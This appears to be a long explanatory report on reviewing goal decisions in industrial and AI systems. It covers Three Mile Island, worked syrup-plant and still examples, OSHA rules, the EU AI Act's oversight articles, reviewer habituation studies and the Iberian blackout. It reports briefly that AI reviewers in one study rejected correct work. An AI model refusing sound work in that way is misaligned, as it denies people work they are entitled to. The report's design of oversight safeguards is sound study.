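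The harder problem is that a response fixed in advance can be wrong. The crew at Three Mile Island were following their training when they cut the emergency cooling, and they did it too quickly for any outside judge to stop them. A former operator at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant, writes in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew had done the same thing in a similar event eighteen months earlier, because "we were told to do it that way". The written procedures were little help. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the one for a stuck-open relief valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed the backup valve.

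Cutting the water was safe only if the system was too full. A first response should therefore be safe under every plausible explanation of the anomaly, and the choice deserves the same review as any other goal decision.

Deciding what an earlier anomaly meant is the best chance to correct a bad response before the next emergency. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier studied an earlier event in which operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He warned that the same error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. He had interpreted the anomaly correctly, but operators received no new instructions before the accident.

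## Setting up the review and testing that it works

A correct judgement, such as the engineer's warning before the Three Mile Island accident, protects a plant only if people act on it. Anyone who sets up a review of goal decisions has to arrange in advance for its judgements to be acted on. For example, before the syrup plant's process engineer proposes raising the spoilage limit from 85 °C to 86 °C, the plant has to settle who will review such a proposal, when, and what happens if they reject it.

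### Who reviews

The reviewer shouldn't report to the person who made the proposal or earn a bonus from the extra output. At the syrup plant, this probably rules out the production manager and leaves the quality manager. But the people furthest from a decision often know the least about it. If nobody at a plant is both independent and knowledgeable, an outsider could choose an insider to question and then make the decision.

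Adding a second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of bad proposals. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − (0.3 × 0.3), or 91%. If the second signs because the first did, the plant pays for two reviews and still catches only 70%.

Two reviewers can also each assume the other is responsible. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they tested their oversight framework on a hiring system with two official overseers. One named person should therefore be responsible for each decision, even if others advise.

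### Before or after the change

A review before the change prevents the most loss, but it also delays every good decision. At the price used earlier, running the tank one degree hotter earns the plant $2 an hour, so a two-day review costs $96. If the higher limit could spoil a $23,000 batch, the review is worth the delay when it has more than about one chance in 240 of preventing that loss.

Reviewing a change after it takes effect makes sense when waiting would do more harm than a mistake would, and the plant can undo the mistake. The daily update to the price list might qualify. But people get used to a change once it is in place. Once the plant has promised customers the extra syrup, the quality manager will find it harder to ask for the old limit back.

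Another option is to approve only a trial. The plant could run one tank at the new limit for a week, so that the change affects only that tank while the plant gathers evidence.

### What the reviewer sees

The proposer writes the one-page statement described earlier, so the reviewer should also see a list of every setting that will change, taken directly from the system. An engineer might describe a proposal as "raise the limit by one degree" and forget that the new file also moves the alarm from 83 °C to 84 °C.

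The order in which the reviewer sees information also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people saw a risk score before making a decision. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity between outcomes, because people anchored on the number. The quality manager could avoid some of this anchoring by writing down a preferred limit before reading the engineer's figure.

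More material doesn't necessarily help reviewers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI models that were checking work for compliance with rules. The evidence of any error was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to confidently reject correct work, though they did not make the models miss errors. Human reviewers may react differently, but a plant should check that extra documentation improves decisions before requiring it.

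### The power to refuse

In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise students' grades according to their schools' past results. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the case as an example of symbolic oversight.

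A formal veto may not be enough. The EDPS points out that people hesitate to override a system if they fear the consequences of being wrong or feel less expert than the system. A quality manager could hesitate to overrule a confident engineer for the same reasons. One remedy is to have the proposal lapse unless the reviewer approves it. A director may still need the power to overrule the reviewer, but should have to sign the register and give a reason.

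*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a list of four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. A veto satisfies only the first, which is having the means to change the outcome. The overseer also needs enough knowledge to see what is wrong, control over their own conduct (they are not exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly.

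### Locks

A rule that every change needs approval works only if everyone follows it. At the investment firm Two Sigma, change tickets went unreviewed. A technical lock makes the system itself reject an unapproved change, and one common design works like this:

1. The engineer submits a new settings file.
2. Software calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that comes out differently if even one digit changes.
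3. The reviewer reads the file and approves that fingerprint.
4. Before loading any file, the controller recalculates the fingerprint. If nobody has approved it, the controller keeps the old settings.

This lock prevents an engineer from getting approval for 86 °C and then loading 95 °C, whether by mistake or on purpose. But somebody always has the administrator's password, which can switch the lock off, so the plant should automatically message the reviewer whenever anyone uses that password.

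### Expiry dates

An approval should run out, because a limit that suited last year's syrup may not suit this year's. How long it should last depends on the cost of another review and the cost of leaving a stale decision in place. If a good setting goes stale at random and nobody notices until the next review, the cheapest interval is roughly:

Days between reviews = √(2 × cost of a review ÷ (chance per day of going stale × daily loss once stale))

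Suppose a review costs $500, the setting goes stale about once in 500 days, and a stale setting costs the plant $20 an hour, or $480 a day. The interval between reviews is then √(1,000 ÷ 0.96), or about 32 days. The formula has the same form as the one for ordering sugar, since both balance a fixed cost against one that grows with the interval. If the staff would notice a stale setting without a review, the plant can wait longer between reviews.

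The plant also has to decide what happens on the expiry date. If the system only sends a reminder, the expired decision stays in force until someone changes it. It is safer for the limit to drop back automatically to 85 °C, but engineers need to check beforehand that the sudden change won't cause problems.

### An emergency route

Some changes can't wait for a reviewer, and if there is no legitimate way to make them quickly, people will learn to bypass the review. For example, the score that ranks US patients for lung transplants has an emergency route.

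European law has a model for such a route. *Article 26*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the EU's AI Act, describes the rule for police who use AI to identify a suspect in recorded footage. With some exceptions, they must ask a judge or a similar authority for permission beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data.

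The deadline, the outside reviewer and the automatic reversal would all work at the syrup plant. In an emergency, a shift supervisor could change a limit alone, but the system would restore the old value after 48 hours unless the outside reviewer had approved the new one. The review should take place even if the emergency is over by then, because otherwise nobody will ask whether it was a real emergency.

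### How human review fails in practice

Much evidence suggests that people often miss a machine's errors when an organisation puts them in charge of checking it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of which were proposed or enacted laws. He found two flaws in the policies. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because agencies can point to the human overseer, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

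The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion and lists assumptions that organisations wrongly make. They assume that a system will meet only the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand over to a person if anything unusual happens. They assume that its advice won't influence the person's judgement, and that the person has real authority to reject it. They also assume that a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

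The assumption about influence is the easiest to test. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment on the automation bias described earlier, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists, including the experienced ones, became significantly less accurate.

The evidence also goes against the idea that people and machines do better together. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, summarise a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combinations also did better when the AI was no better than the person.

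Two recent studies of software development show how reviewers change over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through a total of 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
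| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The reviewers whose approval rates rose the most also cut their comments the most, which looks more like fading attention than well-founded trust. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, though, so better code might explain the rise in approvals instead.

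*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company met the goal in ten months. The number of changes per reviewer also roughly doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

Yet the share of changes that the company later had to reverse stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes. Perhaps the lighter review was good enough, or perhaps those measures miss problems that a thorough review used to catch, such as a change that runs without errors but does the wrong thing. Setting the target was itself a decision about goals, and the target counted finished changes regardless of how well anyone had reviewed them.

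### Whether this applies to rare decisions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who check individual outputs, which is a different job from reviewing a new temperature limit. Green's argument covers only human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, and the EDPS paper covers only real-time oversight.

There are good reasons to expect reviews of goal decisions to go better than checks of individual outputs. Faas and colleagues gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. A quality manager who has an afternoon to review one proposal is not under that time pressure, and is unlikely to become numb to a task that comes up four times a year. The EDPS favours real-time oversight because a person can still step in before the output takes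 effect. For a goal decision, this means holding the review before the change is made.

Green proposes that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that any human oversight they plan will work, and submit the justification for public approval before using the algorithm. This is close to a review of goal decisions, but he doesn't test it.

Other failures seem likely to carry over. Ofqual's advisory group reviewed the algorithm itself rather than individual grades, but it was still useless because it lacked power. One number is enough to cause anchoring, so a reviewer may anchor on an engineer's 86 °C just as people do on a risk score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help human judges who have seen the answer of an AI they know is usually right, and an experienced engineer is usually right too.

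Because bad proposals are rare, the reviewer also gets very little practice at catching them. If one proposal in 20 is bad and the plant makes four a year, the reviewer will see a bad one about every five years. Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use applies to reviewers as much as to operators.

Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on AI oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or is purely theoretical. It seems reasonable to expect that people reviewing goal decisions will tire less, but will defer no less and have no more authority. An organisation that wants to know how well its own review works will have to test it.

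### The "Keeping an Eye on AI" framework

Gaube and colleagues give the most complete recent account of how the parts of oversight work together. They describe a loop of four steps. Overseers monitor the system, which includes gathering information and interpreting signals. They then assess risk by comparing the risks with what the oversight is meant to achieve, decide what to do, and intervene, which produces new information to monitor.

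The loop can run in three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects one AI-written report. In systemic oversight, a developer notices over many reports that the AI is getting worse and retrains it. In compliance oversight, an official enforces laws and contracts, for example by ordering the developer to retrain the system.

Reviews of goal decisions fit best in the systemic layer, though imperfectly. In the framework, retraining is an intervention by an overseer. But retraining can also change the system's goals, which would make it a goal decision, so the developer who retrains the system also needs a reviewer.

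The framework also lists five conditions for good oversight, three for monitoring and two for intervening. They work as a quick check on the arrangements for the syrup plant's temperature limit:

| Condition | Question for the plant |
|---|---|
| Information availability | Does the quality manager hear about every change to the limit, the alarm and the price list? |
| Information detection | Will the quality manager notice that the new file moves the alarm as well? |
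| Information interpretation | Does the quality manager know how quickly syrup spoils at 86 °C? |
| Oversight capability | Is the quality manager allowed to refuse, and willing to? |
| Intervention feasibility | Can the plant go back to 85 °C in the middle of a batch? |

Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. It helped them spot unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

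### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" AI systems, and the text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
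- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

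These high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

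One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

Article 14 deals mainly with outputs and operation. It gives someone the means to reject a hospital alert or switch off the alert system, but it doesn't require anyone to review the choice of alert threshold. Its provision on anomalies comes closest to covering goal decisions, but it requires only that overseers can detect and deal with anomalies, not that a second person checks the explanation for an anomaly. Other articles require providers to manage risks and control modifications, so the Act as a whole goes further.

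Many goal decisions fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used solely to optimise performance doesn't count as having a safety function. If the syrup plant used AI to choose the most profitable temperature, that software would probably not be high-risk as a safety component, even though it sets the plant's goals.

### Matching changes to approvals

The most basic test of a review is whether changes go through it. An auditor compares the system's own log of every settings change with the register of approvals. Each change should match an earlier approval of the same new value for the same setting, except emergency changes, which should match a later review.

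Auditors often check a random sample instead, which is a poor way to find a small number of unapproved changes. Suppose the plant made 60 changes last year and 6 of them had no approval. An auditor who picks 10 at random will miss all six only if every one of them is among the 50 changes left unchecked. The chance of that is:

50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 × 47/57 × 46/56 × 45/55 ≈ 0.32

If six of the 60 changes were unapproved, an auditor who sampled 10 would have a 32% chance of finding none of them. A sample of 23 would reduce that chance to below 5%. If only one change were unapproved, a sample of 10 would miss it 83% of the time. Matching all 60 changes to their approvals would miss none, and a computer can do most of the matching.

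This is true only if the log is complete, and someone who can change a setting may also be able to delete the record. The plant should store the log where the people who edit settings can't alter it. The auditor can also compare the live settings with the last approved values. If the live limit is 87 °C and the register has 86 °C, somebody changed it, even if the log has no record of it. Neither check will find a goal decision that isn't in the software, such as a new bonus formula.

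### Planting flawed proposals

Matching shows that somebody approved each change, but not that the reviewer would have caught a bad one. To test the reviewer, the plant can submit proposals with deliberate flaws. One might stretch the quality scale without changing the weights, as in the earlier example. Another might list the drawbacks of the current setting but leave out the people who would lose from the change.

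The lock needs to identify planted proposals so that none can take effect, even if a reviewer approves it. It is fairer to tell reviewers that these tests happen, but not when. They may then check every proposal more carefully, which would inflate the test results but also improve the review.

Some planted proposals should be sound, because a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every flaw. Suppose two reviewers each receive ten flawed proposals and ten sound ones:

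| | Flawed proposals refused | Sound proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Reviewer B | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Reviewer A catches more of the flaws but hardly distinguishes good proposals from bad ones. *Beyond Accuracy* similarly reports that measuring accuracy alone did not reveal AI reviewers' tendency to reject sound work.

With so few flaws, this test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches them. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The test is therefore more useful for detecting a review that catches almost nothing than for comparing two decent reviewers. The missed flaws are also worth studying individually.

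### Refusals, emergencies and bad outcomes

The plant should also count how often reviewers refuse a proposal or send it back for changes. A refusal rate of zero could mean that the engineers only submit good ideas, or that the review is a formality. The planted proposals help show which. If reviewers approved 40 real proposals in a row but caught most of the planted flaws, the engineers are probably submitting good ideas.

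Emergency changes need a later review, because without one they are unapproved changes. It is useful to track how many are made, who makes them, and how many are rejected in that review.

The last test starts from the damage. The auditor takes a spoiled batch and works backwards to the decision behind it, in the same way as when listing the plant's decision points. What the auditor finds determines what to repair:

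| Finding | What to repair |
|---|---|
| Nobody had listed this as a goal decision | The list of decision points |
| It was on the list, but nobody reviewed it | The lock |
| A reviewer approved it | The reviewer's information, expertise or independence |
| A reviewer refused it, but it went ahead | The reviewer's authority |

A batch will occasionally spoil even under a sound limit, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the decision was bad. To reduce hindsight bias, the auditor can show the original proposal to someone who doesn't know what happened and ask whether they would have approved it.

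Tracing also depends on old records. Article 26 requires organisations to keep the automatic logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but a wrong goal can easily go unnoticed for longer. The plant should keep its logs at least until the next scheduled review of the decisions they reflect.

### Signs of decay

A review that works at first may stop working later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A plant therefore needs to repeat its tests and watch for warning signs between them.

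The most obvious sign that reviewers aren't paying attention is approvals that take seconds. A one-page, 400-word statement takes well over a minute to read, so a reviewer who approves it in ten seconds hasn't read it. We can infer much less from a slow approval. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the typical time between when code was submitted and when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, while the reviewers wrote fewer comments. The code was probably waiting in a queue. Questions and requested changes are a better measure of attention than how long the review took.

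Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person examine any long run of approvals. What counts as long depends on the usual refusal rate. If a reviewer normally refuses one proposal in ten, 30 approvals in a row would happen by chance only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

Changes that cluster at or just under the review limit are another sign. The syrup plant allows changes of up to one degree without review. If 15 of last quarter's 40 setpoint changes were exactly one degree and none was larger, operators may be keeping changes small to avoid review, or they may just like round numbers. To find out which, the plant could lower the limit to 0.8 degrees for a few months and see whether the cluster moves to 0.8.

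The emergency route can also become routine. If one change in 20 used it last year and one in four does now, either the plant has become much more dangerous or the ordinary review is too slow. If the review is too slow, the plant should speed it up or hire another reviewer, because closing the emergency route would only push people to use the administrator's password. If the same emergency keeps recurring, the plant can agree on a response before it happens again.

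## Limits, setpoints and safety bypasses in industrial control

Since 1992, the US federal workplace-safety agency, OSHA, has required chemical plants to review changes to their processes. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the OSHA rule, covers, with some exceptions, any site that holds more than a set amount of a listed dangerous chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place.

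Employers need written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, operating procedures and facilities. Before each change, they must address the technical reason for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. They must also train the affected workers before starting up again.

The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", defined as one that satisfies the design specification. It doesn't define "change", so nearly every other modification counts as one. In a letter explaining the rule, OSHA (1996) confirmed that even an insignificant modification has to go through the procedure unless it is a replacement in kind. A further safety review before start-up is required only when a modification is significant enough to alter the plant's written safety information.

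The rule's section on changes doesn't mention setpoints, but their usual treatment follows from two documents that every covered plant must keep. The safety information includes safe upper and lower limits for temperatures, pressures and flows, and the operating procedures give the operating limits and the steps for getting back inside them. An operator can move a setpoint within the operating limits without making a change under the rule, because the procedures already allow it. Moving a limit counts as a change because it requires rewriting at least one of the documents.

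Syrup isn't a hazardous chemical, so the rule wouldn't cover the tank. Suppose the same company also has a still that recovers a flammable solvent by boiling it, with these settings:

| Temperature | Purpose |
|---|---|
| 110 °C | Setpoint |
| 105–115 °C | Operating limits, within which operators may choose the setpoint |
| 120 °C | Alarm |
| 130 °C | Interlock, an automatic device that shuts off the steam |
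| 135 °C | Safe upper limit, above which the pressure could damage the vessel |

### Alarms, interlocks and cost functions

OSHA's rule lists alarms and interlocks as process equipment, so it is hard to argue that changing their settings is routine. If the still's cooling fails, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute, which gives the operators five minutes between the alarm and the interlock. If someone raises the alarm setting to 126 °C because the alarm sounds too often, they have only two minutes. If reaching the cooling valve and opening it by hand takes three minutes, the alarm now sounds too late for them to act before the interlock trips, even though the safe upper limit is still 135 °C.

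A bypass temporarily disables an interlock, usually so technicians can test or repair it. Suppose the cooling fails once every ten years and the interlock fails to act one time in 100. If the operators don't step in, the still overheats about once every 1,000 years. During a bypass, the rate is once every ten years, a hundred times higher. Eight hours of bypass therefore adds about as much risk as a month of normal running, and 30 days adds about as much as eight years.

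The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes a 2004 US standard for automatic safety equipment, which requires a procedure to review and approve every change other than a like-for-like replacement. A bypass disables a working interlock without replacing it, so it isn't a like-for-like replacement.

Changes to an optimiser's cost function are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer doubles the value of output in the formula, and the optimiser then holds the still at 115 °C all year instead of 110 °C. Every setpoint is within the operating limits, so the plant's managers could reasonably conclude that the safety rule doesn't apply. But the temperature normally varies by up to 5 °C around the setpoint, so peaks that used to reach 115 °C now reach the alarm at 120 °C. The operators will soon complain about false alarms, and someone will propose raising the alarm to 126 °C.

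OSHA's distinction therefore differs from the one between routine execution and goal decisions. Its rule requires review of a new type of gasket, even though the gasket may not change anyone's goals, and may not require review of a new cost function. A plant that already follows the rule can use the same forms and meetings to review goal decisions, but it has to add reviews of goal decisions that don't threaten a safety limit.

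### Where changes escape review

The exemption for replacements in kind is reliable only if the design specification covers every property that affects safety. If the specification for the still's temperature sensor omits response time, a sensor that lags by 30 seconds satisfies it. The interlock will then act when the solvent is at 131 °C instead of 130 °C, without anyone having reviewed the change.

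Temporary changes are another weak point. The rule requires the plant to consider how long a change needs to last, but not what happens when that time ends. If a technician bypasses an interlock for a planned eight hours and goes home without restoring it, the interlock will stay bypassed while the paperwork still lists the bypass as lasting eight hours.

Staffing changes can escape review because they don't look technical. Richard Fairfax, then OSHA's head of enforcement, tried to prevent this in a memo to the agency's regional offices, *Management of Organizational Change* (2009). Under the memo, a plant must review a cut in the number of operators before making it, because those who remain may be unable to follow the existing procedures. The same applies to a cut in the maintenance budget that makes inspections less frequent, but not to a head office reorganisation that doesn't affect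 the process.

Production targets are harder to bring under review. A target of 15% more solvent a month doesn't itself alter any chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. By Fairfax's reasoning, the plant would need a review if meeting the target required rewriting a procedure. It could probably avoid one if the operators met the target by running the still hotter within its limits and putting off repairs when they could. Yet the target may affect how people run the still more than any setting in the control system does.

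The rule also lets the employer decide who authorises a change, so a production manager could approve a change that increases their own bonus. It requires an audit at least every three years by at least one person who knows the process, but that person doesn't have to be independent.

### A register for the still

The table shows how the company might handle eight decisions about the still. Apart from the five-year hazard review, which the OSHA rule requires, the approvers and dates are suggestions.

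| Decision | Approver | Timing | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the setpoint from 110 °C to 113 °C | The operator | Log it immediately | None |
| Fit a temperature sensor that responds more slowly | Instrument engineer from another unit | Before fitting it | Next five-year hazard review |
| Raise the alarm from 120 °C to 126 °C | Process safety manager | Before the change | One year |
| Bypass the interlock to test it | Duty engineer from outside the shift | Before the bypass | Eight hours |
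| Raise the safe upper limit from 135 °C to 140 °C | Process safety manager, advised by a pressure-vessel specialist | Before the change, with a new hazard analysis | Next five-year hazard review |
| Double the value of output in the cost function | Technical manager from another site | Before a one-week trial, then again after it | Three months, or a 20% change in the solvent's price |
| Cut the night shift from three operators to two | Process safety manager | Before the cut, after a timed emergency drill | Six months |
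| Raise the monthly production target by 15% | The company's head of safety | Before managers announce it | End of the year |

The setpoint change is routine and belongs in the ordinary log. The other seven decisions go in the register. The bypass is the only decision that expires within hours, because its risk builds up quickly. If nobody has restored the interlock or renewed the approval after eight hours, the control system should shut off the steam. The night-shift drill should test the worst plausible case, in which one operator is dealing with another problem when the cooling fails.

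The production target is likely to cause the most trouble. Its review should cover only whether the still can make 15% more without running at its limits or skipping maintenance, and what the company will give up if the still can't. Managers may object to asking the head of safety about a commercial decision, and they would have a point if the review covered whether to sell more solvent.

### The Iberian blackout

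At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. More than 50 million people lost electricity, some for 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, had a panel of 49 experts investigate. Its *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's findings and calls the blackout the first of its kind. The voltage rose until power plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and each disconnection raised it further.

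Spain's main transmission network runs at about 400 kilovolts (kV). Power plants influence its voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage and supplying it raises the voltage. A plant's controller can aim for a particular voltage, absorbing more when the voltage is too high. Or it can hold a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in constant proportion to the plant's output:

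Reactive power = k × output

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that k, the ratio of reactive power absorbed to real power generated, is about 0.2 at a power factor of 0.98. Plants generating 500 megawatts (MW) would therefore absorb about 100 megavars of reactive power. If clouds or a schedule change cut their output to 250 MW, they would absorb only about 50 megavars, even if the voltage was already too high.

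Most of Spain's solar and wind plants held a fixed power factor. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, attributes this to a royal decree of 2014. Nuclear, gas, coal and large hydroelectric plants had to control voltage under a separate rule, Operating Procedure 7.4. The choice of a fixed power factor for renewables may be older than the decree. EPRI (2025), a US electricity research institute, cites rules from 2000 and 2007 and notes that renewable plants had long been required to be able to control voltage, but nobody used this ability.

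People disagree about whether renewable plants could have chosen to control voltage. According to pv Europe, solar industry associations say the law didn't allow it. But *2025-April-28*, a university blog post by scatalan, quotes the 2014 decree as letting plants of 5 MW or more volunteer. The post also quotes an operating procedure under which renewable plants would provide the service "when the regulation allows it". The plants seem to have had permission in principle but no approved way to use it.

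Red Eléctrica proposed a new voltage-control service in June 2021. Spain's energy regulator, CNMC (2025), says it had concerns about the proposal, set up a legal framework in September 2022, and then started two demonstration projects to fit the design to EU law and each technology's capabilities. It approved the new rules on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

### How the voltage got out of control

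The voltage limits also left little room for error. ENTSO-E's press briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), give an upper limit of 420 kV in Portugal and 435 kV in Spain, and note that Spain's regulator had confirmed that such voltages may occur "on occasion". Red Eléctrica (2025) gives 435 kV as the limit without that qualification. Power Magazine reports that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At 435 kV, the Spanish grid could therefore be within its limit and at most 5 kV below the level at which generators were free to disconnect.

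Half an hour before the collapse, power started swinging back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by connecting more lines and cutting exports, both of which tend to raise the voltage. The swings had also pulled the voltage down, so operators switched off some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They later began switching reactors back on.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
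| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and so absorb about 100 megavars less |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 megavars of absorption |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnect |
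| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt-reactor capacity was connected. Operators would have had to connect the rest by hand, and they didn't have time. They had also asked a gas plant in the south to start up to help control voltage, but it wouldn't have been ready until 14:00. Albustami and Taha, citing the panel's report, write that only equipment that responded automatically could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds.

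### Was the goal wrong?

ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause, and its report does not assign liability. But several of the causes it lists were choices about what the system should aim for. A plant set to a fixed power factor does not adjust its reactive power in response to voltage. The 435 kV limit allows more freedom in running the grid but reduces the safety margin. Conventional plants had to meet their reactive power targets only 75% of the time, with no financial penalty for doing worse and no required response time. The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power reserves could have prevented the cascade, according to Power Magazine.

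Other causes look more like poor execution. Some plants had set their protective equipment to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed. Several conventional plants missed even the 75% target. Power Magazine reports that some settings appeared to be the manufacturer's defaults. Red Eléctrica found that renewable plants missed their power-factor requirements in about 22% of cases, and it traced the first swings to a probable malfunction at one solar plant. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, but the panel also found fault with the generators' settings.

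A lower voltage limit might not have prevented the first disconnection. The main grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected, which was within even Portugal's limit. Red Eléctrica infers that the voltage was too high on the other side of the transformer, inside the plant's own network. Albustami and Taha argue that grid operators should predict the voltage at each plant's protective equipment, because that voltage determines whether the plant disconnects. On their simulated grids, no plant that this method declared safe disconnected within the period the prediction covered. The operators of the real grid were instead watching a limit on the main grid's voltage, much as the crew at Three Mile Island watched a light that didn't show the valve's position.

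Each day, Red Eléctrica also decides how many conventional plants must run to control voltage, and running more of them costs money. EPRI notes that the number of large voltage-controlling generators online that day was the lowest in recent years. Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said the operator hadn't scheduled enough of them, according to pv magazine. Red Eléctrica puts more weight on the failure of the plants that were running to absorb as much reactive power as they should have.

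The panel's findings therefore support only a modest version of the claim that goal decisions caused the blackout. Long-standing choices about what to aim for left the grid fragile, but the findings don't establish that changing any one of them would have prevented the collapse. It also isn't clear that more review would have helped, since a regulator was already reviewing the rule on voltage control, and the plants kept their old instructions for the four years this took. A register that lists only proposed changes would miss this problem. It also needs an entry for the old setting, with the name of someone responsible for it and a date after which keeping it requires a fresh decision.

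### What Spain changed afterwards

The new version of Procedure 7.4 lets renewable plants help control voltage, though it took months to come into full effect. Naturgy, one of Spain's large generating companies, challenged the new rules in court (CNMC, *Resolución de 15 de octubre de 2025*, 2025).

Sharp voltage swings returned that autumn. On 7 October, Red Eléctrica asked for urgent changes to several procedures, according to the regulator, CNMC (2025). CNMC approved changes to three of them for 30 days and later extended that period by 15 days. Red Eléctrica discussed a further proposal with the industry in December, and CNMC sent it out for consultation. On 19 January 2026, CNMC changed the same three procedures again, according to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026). Because the original changes had an expiry date, someone had to justify keeping them.

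In July 2026, CNMC (2026) published another revision of Procedure 7.4. The decision also discusses how quickly plants must respond and how to check that they do. The panel had identified weaknesses in both areas. It recommended voltage control instead of fixed power factors where possible, automatic switching of shunt reactors, and a voltage range of 380–420 kV for Spain. These recommendations are voluntary.

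### AI in operational technology

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance covers much more than security.

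The guidance distinguishes AI that gives advice from AI that directly influences control. If software only recommends maintenance, for example, engineers can put its recommendations through the plant's existing change procedure. The guidance urges caution with direct control because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and it advises plants to limit such control unless a person is involved. It also says large language models are almost certainly unsuitable for safety decisions.

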